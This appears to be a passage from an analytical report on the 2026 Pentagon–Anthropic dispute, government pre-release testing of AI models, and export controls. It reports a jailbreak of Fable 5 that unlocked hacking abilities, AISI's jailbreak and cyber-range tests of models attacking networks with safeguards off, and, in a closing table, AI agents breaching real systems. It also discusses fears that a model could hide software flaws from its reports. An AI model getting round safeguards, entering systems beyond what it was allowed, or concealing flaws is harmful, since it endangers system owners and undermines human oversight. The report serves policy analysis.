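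The brief names no member company and gives no cost figures, so it is better evidence that compliance was burdensome than of how burdensome it was. Some of the work also had a purpose unrelated to Anthropic, because a contractor that does not know which AI models its products depend on would have trouble replacing any of them, whatever the reason.

The brief also shows that the post still caused doubt after government lawyers had disowned its legal effect. The associations asked whether a cloud platform that offers Claude alongside dozens of other models was a "partner" of the military and would therefore have to stop offering Claude to customers with no government connection. The answer under the clause is no, but Hegseth had not withdrawn the post. Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* (2026), a law firm's bulletin for contractors, includes an update dated 27 March, the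 day after Lin's injunction. Companies without a lawyer following the case week by week could easily have acted on rules that no longer applied.

### How customers and agencies responded

Many companies acted without waiting for written direction. The government did not dispute that, before the March injunction, defence contractors with Claude in their products had begun to assess their reliance on it and that many were looking to end that reliance. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with what the company described as "deep fear, confusion, and doubt". Investors raised similar concerns.

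The move away from Anthropic spread beyond defence work. One Anthropic partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines and is not involved in the Pentagon's dispute. President Trump's order to all agencies partly explains this. An internal State Department message told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub", meaning as a subcontractor. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that looks after nuclear warheads, told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's models.

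Neither of the two supply-chain laws required a company to stop using Claude for the Food and Drug Administration. Lin later treated these effects as part of the harm that justified her ruling. They suggest that the public label caused much of the damage, since a customer that reads "supply-chain risk" in the news may not check which contracts it covers. A company can also drop a supplier just to avoid an argument with an important client.

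Palantir had the hardest job, because the military used Claude mainly through its Maven Smart System. In March, Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, expected it to take more than a month just to begin moving off Anthropic's products. The military was then using them in the war with Iran. A source familiar with the military's use of Claude told CBS News that it was mainly used to sift through large numbers of intelligence reports, summarise them and find patterns faster than an analyst could.

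Two accounts conflict on when Maven stopped using Claude. On 10 September, Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work had moved to other models and that the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But several people familiar with the matter told the BBC in early October that Claude was embedded in Maven and had still been in use a week earlier for intelligence analysis and in operations against Iran.

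Michael had a reason to describe the move as quick and smooth, because he had led the talks with Anthropic and written the case against it. The BBC's sources include former officials and contractors who have worked closely with the Pentagon on AI, but several spoke anonymously, and some may have known only part of the system. Both accounts could be partly right if Palantir had replaced Claude as the main model in Maven months earlier while some users or functions stayed on it. On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". That was six days after the deadline in Davies's second memorandum and more than five weeks after the one Hegseth announced in February.

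The D.C. Circuit had upheld the designation ten days before that statement. The Pentagon had nearly finished the move before the judges ruled, although MeriTalk's headline, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*, links the two events. It had also continued after the California ruling went against it. Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that a senior official reaffirmed the blacklist on 3 September despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. She described the administration as "not entirely aligned" on Anthropic.

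OpenAI and xAI supplied much of the replacement. OpenAI later had to amend the deal it had announced on the day of Hegseth's post, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to NPR's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Michael told reporters that military users of Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both, but he offered no test results. He also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because any developer can fall behind its rivals. That is a sound reason to pay for a second and third supplier, but the Pentagon could have done so without declaring Anthropic a security risk.

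Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the BBC that the delay showed these systems "are not just plug and play". A military that needs seven months to change models depends heavily on its current supplier, which was the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic's terms. The delay kept Anthropic in Maven for a while, but the company did not regain its contract terms or its status.

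Contractors that had rebuilt their products could not be sure the rules would stay the same. In July, Breaking Defense noted that if the government lost in court, agencies and contractors could have to undo much of the work. The full D.C. Circuit may still rehear the section 4713 case, but a company that has already paid to replace Claude and test the rebuilt product may not pay again to restore Claude.

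### Forecast losses and the company's growth

Anthropic told the California court that if the government's measures stood in full and it could do no business with federal agencies or defence contractors, it expected to lose between 50% and 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. It also expected its total revenue for 2026 to fall by "multiple billions of dollars". The government did not rebut the forecast but pointed to the rise in the company's valuation, which Lin attributed to the protection of her injunction.

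Her reply is correct but limited. The forecast assumed that Trump's order to the agencies, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings and the formal exclusion from Pentagon systems would all apply together. The order and the ban were in effect for only four weeks before Lin suspended them. Nobody has therefore seen how all three together would have affected Anthropic's sales, and the company's later growth can't show that the forecast was too high.

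The section 4713 designation stayed in force, so part of the forecast was tested. In October, when Anthropic asked for a rehearing, Reuters reported, in a story carried by CNA, that the company says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The report does not separate defence work from customers who left for other reasons. Some of the loss could come from deals that customers postponed in March and later signed. If the injunction protected most of the company's business, as Lin found, a loss of that size would have to come largely from the first four weeks, the remaining designation, or customers who stayed away despite the injunction. All of these are possible, but Anthropic has an interest in a large figure while it is asking judges to end the designation.

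When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, buyers knew that the D.C. Circuit had upheld the designation, so they evidently did not expect it to cripple the company. That is some evidence against the worst fears of March, although the share price also reflects hopes about a rehearing or a settlement, and general enthusiasm for AI. We can learn little from it about the billions in sales that Anthropic reports losing, because a company can lose that much in a year and still grow quickly if demand elsewhere rises faster.

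The designation therefore did most of its lasting damage in the defence market, where Anthropic had been the first large AI developer to work on classified systems and its competitors now hold the contracts. Anthropic's revenue and share price do not reflect what contractors spent on searching their software, rebuilding products and signing certifications.

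## Agreements to test models before release

While the Pentagon was removing Claude from its systems, the Commerce Department still had an agreement to test Anthropic's new models before their public release. According to MeriTalk, the department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024.

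In January 2025 President Trump rescinded the Biden administration's main order on AI. That ended a plan for the Commerce Department to collect safety test results from developers of powerful models, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The voluntary agreements remained in effect. The renamed centre kept testing models and published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, although observers had expected it to switch from safety to speeding up AI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

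### What a developer hands over

On 5 May 2026 CAISI, a centre within the standards institute NIST, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It said it had also renegotiated its older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. The agreements let the government evaluate a model before release, assess it again afterwards and do related research, according to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

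Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with reduced or no safeguards, because a public model refuses many dangerous requests and a refusal doesn't show what the model could do for an attacker who got around it. Testers therefore get a more dangerous model than ordinary customers do. These versions resemble what the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic, a model that does not refuse lawful tasks, but CAISI uses them only for tests.

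Evaluators from other parts of the government may take part in the testing, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies, regularly gives feedback. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which matters particularly for weapons because an official may need secret information to judge whether a model's answer would help someone build one.

NIST described the dangers CAISI tested for only as "national security-related capabilities and risks". Testing had become routine by May, when CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that developers had still not released. NIST did not break the figure down by company or danger, or state how often a developer changed a model as a result, so the figure does not show how much difference the testing made.

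### What a developer does not get

CAISI promised to share information with developers and help them with "voluntary product improvements", and it acts as their main point of contact in the government for testing. It did not offer to certify that models are safe. A model that CAISI has tested still needs separate security approvals, like those Claude received in 2025, before agencies can run it.

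Testing by CAISI also does not lead to a purchase. The Pentagon chooses its own suppliers and runs its own tests, and the announcement does not require it to consider CAISI's.

The agreements give no legal protection against a supply-chain risk designation. An official must rule out less intrusive measures before making one, and a lawyer could reasonably argue that testing by another department is such a measure when the concern is a hidden fault. But neither exclusion law requires the official to consult CAISI.

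### Anthropic's agreement during the designation

When CAISI made its announcement, the section 4713 designation was in force and the D.C. Circuit was due to hear Anthropic's challenge to it in two weeks. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memorandums of understanding). Neither the spokesperson nor the announcement mentioned the designation.

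They gave no date for the renegotiation, so Anthropic may have agreed to the new terms before or after the March designation. The company does not appear to have commented publicly on the renewal. In May, one department was accepting Anthropic's unreleased models for security testing while another was telling its contractors to remove the company's products.

These positions can be reconciled. A government can want to inspect a model because it distrusts the developer, and it can test a model without relying on it in battle. The agreement is therefore poor evidence that officials trusted Anthropic, but better evidence that the company kept cooperating despite an obvious reason to stop.

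As far as the public record shows, no CAISI result counted for or against the designation. Michael's memorandum and the D.C. Circuit majority relied on other grounds.

This omission is partly explained by the fact that CAISI mostly measures what a model could do in the wrong hands, whereas the Pentagon said it feared what Anthropic might do to a model. Good results on CAISI's tests would not have settled that concern. Still, testers with early access to models with reduced safeguards are about as well placed as anyone outside the company to look for deliberate faults, and the Pentagon's case would have been stronger if it had asked them to do so.

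Suspicion of Anthropic did affect the testing body, CAISI, in another way. In April the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to run it, and replaced him within days with Chris Fall. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the department removed Burns after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a department official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in another direction. The official gave no competing reason, so the Post's version seems more likely.

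### The June executive order

On 2 June Trump signed an order creating a second route for testing, focused on hacking. It told officials to develop a classified benchmark for models' cyber abilities and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross it, according to the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

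Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. It can then give officials access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners", whom the government may help to choose. The public may have to wait longer, because the partners get it first. The order calls for protecting the developer's trade secrets and guarding against leaks by insiders.

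A May draft of the order allowed a period of up to 90 days, but some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). BGR also noted that the final text added the commerce secretary to the list of officials to consult. However, the order does not name CAISI, which had described itself a month earlier as industry's main contact for testing.

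The choice of the NSA matters more for a developer that, like Anthropic, is in dispute with the Pentagon over usage restrictions, because the NSA is part of the Pentagon. Under the new arrangement, such a developer would show its unreleased model to an agency of the department it is in dispute with. CAISI is in a department that does not buy weapons. The NSA has good reasons to be involved, since few other government bodies know as much about hacking, but a developer could reasonably worry about what else the Pentagon, as a customer, would learn.

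The administration had extended CAISI's agreements to three more companies a month before the order. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) overlooked these agreements when it called the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing before release.

By its terms, Trump's order does not authorize a compulsory licence and creates no right enforceable against the government. A developer that gives the government early access to its model gets no promise in return. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reported doubts that the exchange would work when its benefits are so unclear.

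Three days later Trump signed a memorandum on AI and national security that bears directly on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. According to Just Security, it requires national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable or secretly alter an AI system they depend on. This rule addresses Michael's original fear and applies to every supplier. Such a clause would have been a plausible milder measure in March, although it would not have settled who decides what Claude may be used for.

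### Export controls on a model after release

Early contact with officials gave Anthropic little protection. On 12 June, ten days after the executive order, the government barred all foreign nationals from using the company's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and the more capable Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

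Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department contains CAISI, signed the letter, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specific details of the security concern.

The concern was a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that stop a model from helping with attacks. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the day before to warn him about it. Amazon and five other companies testing the release had found a workaround in Fable 5 that gave users access to the full hacking abilities of the stronger model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

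Administration officials told Axios that Anthropic had released Fable knowing a jailbreak was possible and had failed to "honor" the June order. Anthropic replied that the government had explicitly approved the release (Axios' *They screwed us* (2026)). It also considered the jailbreak narrow and the risk no different from that of models already on the market.

Both accounts of the approval could be true, because officials can clear a model based on what they know and someone can find a new way around its safeguards the following week. If the workaround did what Amazon reported, the administration had a real security argument. But its complaint about the order is weak, because the order was voluntary and officials still had until August to design the framework it called for.

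The controls ended on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Access returned the next day. CAISI's director had been holding technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick discussed access to advanced models with other governments at the G7 summit. CAISI may have helped find a solution, but officials above it decided to impose and lift the controls.

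A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was "completely unrelated" to the export controls. That is legally correct, because the controls rested on different powers and addressed a different danger. The claim is less convincing politically, since another official in the same story complained that "everybody said Anthropic was a bad actor" and that those who had wanted to give the company a chance now felt let down.

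### A private framework and a weaker centre

Administration officials told CAISI in June to pause its public reports on models while they put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the Wall Street Journal. Fall resigned in July after about three months, and Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director.

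On 4 August White House staff went through the new testing framework with companies, including Anthropic. Forlini (2026) reported that they did not plan to publish it, so only participating companies would know the details. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Axios learned some of the framework's contents from people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers only closed models, whose developers keep the underlying files to themselves, and only those that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the model would sit in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and officials from several agencies would take part. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form,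 which makes the results more relevant to the product but leaves less time to fix what the testers find.

There is good reason to keep the benchmark itself secret, because publishing the questions would let developers train on them and would show attackers what officials worry about. Secrecy about the rules is harder to justify. A company outside the process can't tell whether its next model is covered, and nobody outside can check whether officials treat a company they dislike the same way as its competitors, which is a practical concern for Anthropic.

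By October the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally.

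Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. It needs the money, since its budget of $10 million a year is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. But this influence would do little to help a developer seeking an impartial verdict, because the officials receiving the test results would be closer to those deciding whom to punish.

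### The British institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government set up in 2023, also depends on developers' consent. Its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of AI's risks, and it buys no weapons, so a developer can work with it without also negotiating a military contract. However, the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, helps with its hacking tests.

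The institute still publishes detailed results, which CAISI has not done since June, and it covers competing developers. In April it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later became the second model to complete it, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

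The institute then spent five months building a harder test called Zero Energy. It simulates a small company that does sensitive research, with separate office, administration and research networks and software that automatically detects attacks. The designers planted no weaknesses for a model to find. On 1 December the institute published the results for two OpenAI models in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

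Each model started on a separate machine with a connection to the network but no login. The testers instructed it only to recover the stored, scrambled password of the research network's main administrator, which would give it control of the Windows computers there.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
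| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The models formed theories about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said he had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

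The institute acknowledged that a router error let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they did not have to break in from outside. It also noted that no human defenders were watching, the testers had turned off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons, and OpenAI's safeguards were disabled. The result therefore shows that the models can take over a well-protected small network once they can reach its internal services, but not that a criminal using the public version could do the same to a company with an alert security team. The next version of the test will include one starting point outside the network and one inside.

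Even with those limits, the finding is relevant to OpenAI's safety rules. The company rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if, among other things, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had already written that it could not rule out that level for Astra. Zero Energy looks much like that description, apart from the head start, and the evidence comes from a body that does not sell the model.

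Publication also made the result useful to people outside the test. The National Cyber Security Centre advised British organisations to reassess their defences and to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Officials in Washington may be learning similar lessons from similar tests, but CAISI would not share them with a hospital or a small supplier.

Such openness can harm a developer. On 9 June, three days before the export controls, the institute's Xander Davies announced on X that his team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. Within a few hours of getting access, the team had extracted malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, it could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack. SiliconANGLE (2026) found it unclear whether this work influenced Washington, and the Wall Street Journal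 traced the controls to Amazon's report. Of all published government tests, this one came closest to playing a part in an American action against Anthropic, though that action was the export controls, not the Pentagon's designation.

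## Claude Mythos Preview and the officials who wanted it

Two months before the export controls, Anthropic had been more careful with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. It judged the model too good at hacking to sell to the public and told senior US officials about it first. Several parts of the government wanted Mythos, but the Pentagon's leaders kept the supply-chain risk designation in place.

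### What Mythos could do and who got it

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model whose hacking ability came with its coding ability. When Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, the company wrote that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the software flaws that let attackers in. Mythos had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The British institute's tests that month showed that it could also sometimes carry out a long attack from start to finish.

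Defenders and attackers can both use such a model to find software flaws, and whoever finds a flaw first has the advantage. Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start through Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations run Mythos on their own code. It began with about 50 partners, including Amazon's cloud business. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, they found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. That figure counts discoveries, and someone still has to repair each flaw and users have to install the repair.

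The company then extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, most of which provide critical infrastructure to many others. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining. Anthropic wrote that the expansion followed several weeks of close work with its partners, the security industry, maintainers of open-source software and the US government. This describes consultation but does not establish that officials approved the list of organisations.

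Everyone else could only read about the model. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* noted that Anthropic had published a 244-page model card, a document on a model's abilities and risks, and that it had never before done so for a model it was not selling. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Limits Release of New AI Model Over Cyber Concerns*, Anthropic did not intend to make Mythos Preview generally available but hoped to offer models of that class widely once it had better safeguards.

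A company official told Defense One (2026) that Anthropic had briefed senior people across the US government on the offensive and defensive uses of Mythos. The people briefed included staff at CAISI and at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian government networks and services such as power and water. "Bringing government into the loop early" had been a priority from the start, the official said. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026) reported that the briefings came before any release outside the company, and Anthropic told Platformer the same (*Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*).

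These accounts all come from Anthropic, though the government did not dispute them in court. Anthropic had a self-interested reason as well as a public-spirited one to brief officials first, because its position would have been considerably worse if they had learned from the news that a company the Pentagon called a security risk had built a powerful hacking tool.

### The agencies that wanted the model

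Intelligence officials showed interest within days. A person familiar with the thinking at several intelligence agencies told Nextgov/FCW that the agencies wanted secure code and wanted to use AI to find weaknesses in networks. Another person said analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA) were already discussing the model. The NSA defends the government's most sensitive networks and breaks into foreign ones, so Mythos could help with either job.

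On 17 April, seven weeks after President Trump wrote of Anthropic's technology, "We don't need it, we don't want it", Dario Amodei met senior White House officials. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, called the talks "productive and constructive" and said they covered "opportunities for collaboration" on Mythos, in a sworn declaration quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

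Anthropic also gave the court news reports from about the same time. According to those reports, the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees agencies' spending, was "setting up protocols that would allow their agencies to begin using" Mythos, and the NSA and NASA had begun to deploy it. Ramasamy added that Anthropic had put substantial resources into securing critical software, at no cost to its national security customers, and was in frequent contact with several agencies about how best to use the model.

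NASA was legally free to do this because Judge Lin's injunction of 26 March had suspended Trump's order. The NSA, however, was part of the Pentagon and therefore subject to the section 4713 designation, which the D.C. Circuit left in force the day after the Mythos announcement, and to the department's order to remove Anthropic's products from all systems. The NSA may have had an exemption for a critical mission. Or officials may have thought that a free trial was not a purchase, although that would not explain how the trial fitted with the removal order. The Pentagon gave the California court no explanation.

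| Part of the government | Action against Anthropic | Dealings over its models |
|---|---|---|
| White House | Trump's order to all agencies, 27 February | Talks with Amodei, 17 April; budget office protocols for Mythos |
| Commerce Department | Several offices removed Anthropic's products in early March; export controls from 12 to 30 June | CAISI's briefing on Mythos and its testing agreement |
| NASA | Cut off at least some access to Anthropic's services around the end of February | Reported use of Mythos from April |
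| NSA | Subject to the Pentagon's removal order | Reported use of Mythos from April |
| Pentagon leadership | Designation of 3 March, reaffirmed on 3 June | Contract talks until 4 March |

The White House, the Commerce Department and, if the NSA is counted, the Pentagon each had officials on both sides of the dispute, though people often describe it as the Pentagon against everyone else. What officials wanted seems to have depended largely on their jobs. People who protect networks had an obvious use for Mythos, while Emil Michael and Pete Hegseth had spent months arguing with Anthropic over contract terms.

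Agencies could also use Mythos without accepting or rejecting Anthropic's position on the two restrictions that the contract talks had broken down over, because looking for flaws in software involves neither mass surveillance of Americans nor lethal autonomous weapons. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had allowed offensive cyber operations since at least January. Cybersecurity was probably the easiest field for the two sides to cooperate in, so the agencies' interest is little evidence of whether they would have accepted those restrictions in their own contracts.

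It is hard to separate the effect of the briefings from the effect of the model. Agencies would surely have wanted Mythos even if they had first read about it on 7 April. Early notice gave them time to ask questions and gave Anthropic contacts among officials, which may have made the White House meeting easier to arrange. But a company with an ordinary model could have briefed the same officials just as early and received few of these requests.

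### Official control over the later models

Any goodwill Anthropic gained in April did not protect its next models. Anthropic says officials explicitly approved the release of Fable 5, but after the launch the government stopped it through the export controls of 12 June, which also covered Mythos 5.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the measure as an "is-informed letter", which tells a particular firm that it needs a licence, rather than a general rule. Anthropic had to obtain a licence before any export, re-export or domestic transfer of its Mythos and Fable models to a foreign person. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered even Anthropic's own employees who were not US citizens. Mayer Brown described the use of export controls on AI models, and on access to them, as unprecedented.

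Before ending the controls on 30 June, the department authorised Anthropic to release its models to specific trusted partners. This resembled Project Glasswing, except that Anthropic now needed the government's permission, whereas in April it had decided for itself which organisations were safe enough to receive its most dangerous model.

In a statement quoted by EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The June order was hard to judge by that standard because the government had not published it, so Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* had to rely on the company's description.

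A general licence requirement would have taken time to write, and Fable 5 was already in use. But the briefings can be given only limited credit, because officials who knew Anthropic, had tested its models and had seen the caution of Project Glasswing still imposed the controls. They did so the day after the chief executive of Amazon, one of the first Glasswing partners, raised the alarm. A developer can get useful warnings from outsiders who have access to its models, but it cannot control whom else they warn.

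The controls and the designation also rested on different assumptions about Anthropic's products. The Commerce Department treated the models as too capable for foreigners to have, while the Pentagon treated Claude as too unreliable for American forces to depend on. The same model could be both, since one that is excellent at hacking might still refuse a military order.

### The Pentagon's refusal to lift the label

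The Pentagon's lawyers did not soften their position at the D.C. Circuit hearing on 19 May, six weeks after the Mythos announcement. Sharon Swingle, arguing for the government, said there was a "very real prospect of new red lines" from Anthropic and an "increasingly hostile posture", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Kelly Dunbar, arguing for Anthropic, answered that a government that does not trust the model can simply decline to buy it.

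Swingle's argument explains why a successful briefing might not change the Pentagon's position. Anthropic can be completely honest about what Mythos does and still forbid some new use of it after the briefing. The caution of Project Glasswing may have made that worry worse, because it showed a supplier deciding by itself who should have an exceptionally useful model. That would not have reassured an official who already resented Anthropic's say over military uses. But the worry concerns future terms, and a buyer can refuse unwelcome terms when they arrive.

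On 3 June the Pentagon turned down Anthropic's request for reconsideration. Both sides still wanted the court to decide the case, and Anthropic complained that the government should have told it about the decision sooner (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*).

The disagreement inside the administration became public in September. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Axios that Anthropic was "back on the right side" and said, "we trust Anthropic", according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. Michael replied on X a day later, on 3 September, that Anthropic "is still a designated Supply Chain Risk" at the department and for the defence industrial base.

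Lutnick's statement of trust in Anthropic was the plainest by any senior official during the dispute. He had signed the June letter, so he was not a habitual ally of the company. His word "back" implies that Anthropic had been on the wrong side before. Between June and September, it had accepted security commitments to get the export controls lifted, so his trust may have come more from those commitments than from its openness over Mythos in April.

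It also had no legal effect on the designation. Section 4713 leaves such a decision to the head of the agency that made it, in this case Hegseth. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* contrasted Michael's post with Lin's judgment from the week before, but the two were compatible. Michael was right about the label because Lin had struck down only the section 3252 designation. Trump could have ended the disagreement by telling Hegseth to withdraw the remaining designation, but it was still in place three weeks later, when the D.C. Circuit upheld it.

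### Mythos as evidence in court

The government's interest in Mythos helped Anthropic more in California, where the government's case had come down to distrust of the company. In her judgment of 27 August, Lin reasoned that officials who really feared sabotage would not be discussing work with Anthropic on its newest model "in an array of sensitive contexts". She also cited Hegseth's February threat to compel the company's services and Michael's email of 4 March saying a deal was very close, and wrote that none of this was consistent with a "genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur".

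The government could have tried to explain the apparent contradiction, for example with an official's sworn statement that agencies ran Mythos only on isolated machines or that engineers checked everything it produced. But Lin noted that the government had submitted no evidence on why it would seek such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk. Her inference stood partly because the government had not rebutted it, since a judge who decides a case without a trial has little reason to supply explanations that a party has not offered.

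A reasonable objection to this argument is that Hegseth designated Anthropic, while the White House staff, the budget office and NASA were pursuing Mythos, so their enthusiasm is poor evidence of what he believed. The objection is much weaker against Trump's order to every agency, which Lin was also reviewing, because the same White House that had banned the company was now talking to it about collaboration. The NSA's reported use of Mythos is also harder to dismiss as another department's choice, since the agency is under Hegseth's authority, though nothing shows that he personally approved it.

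The timing is a bigger difficulty, because retaliation depends on what officials thought when they acted, in late February and early March, and Anthropic announced Mythos more than a month later. An official could honestly have feared sabotage in March and decided in April that a model this good was worth the risk. Michael's email and the threat to compel Anthropic's services are better evidence of what officials believed at the time, because they came within days of the designation.

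A government lawyer could also have argued that a suspect model is safer finding flaws than running part of a weapon, because an engineer can check the code for any flaw Mythos reports. But a saboteur's model could omit certain flaws from its reports, and engineers wouldn't know to look for them. Letting a suspected saboteur's hacking tool examine sensitive networks seems a strange risk to take. On balance, Lin's inference is fair about the government as a whole but less secure about Hegseth.

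The judge's ruling did not depend on Mythos. She considered it when weighing the government's security interest against Anthropic's speech under the *Pickering* test, which she had already held did not apply. Her main findings on retaliation, notice and pretext rest on other evidence.

The inference was much weaker in Washington, because the D.C. Circuit majority did not require anyone to fear sabotage. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the court resolved ambiguities in the statute in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down during operations (quoted in The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*). An official can fear this and still want to use Mythos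 to search for software flaws, because a refusal there causes some delay, while a refusal in combat could lead to deaths.

Even so, the agencies' interest in Mythos is relevant to the section 4713 requirement that no less intrusive measure be reasonably available. If the NSA could use an Anthropic model with precautions, the Pentagon might have been able to write similar ones for other systems. That argument is strongest against the 3 June decision, which officials made after two months of experience with Mythos. It would still have to account for the difference between a tool that analysts can set aside when it refuses and one that a commander relies on during an attack.

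## Reporting vulnerabilities and AI intrusions to governments

When Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos in April, it had something to offer them as well as a warning. In the second half of 2026, AI developers had less welcome news to report, including break-ins by their own models. Governments heard some of this news months before the public did, but other parts reached them months late.

| Event | Who learned of it, and when | What followed |
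|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI helped find weaknesses in widely used cryptography | The US government, privately, reportedly from the summer; Britain through the US government; the public on 2 and 5 December | A US call for faster upgrades, official praise for the companies, and a reported request to pause the research |
| Claude models entered real systems during tests | The public, between 30 July and 9 September | Renewed calls for curbs on AI, after similar incidents at other developers |
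| An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June | The Australian government, in September | The prime minister's condemnation and plans for tougher rules |

### The December statement on cryptography

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had each independently discovered flaws in cryptography that the internet relies on. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so fixing them requires replacing the affected algorithms. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies wrote that they had "promptly reported" the flaws to the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

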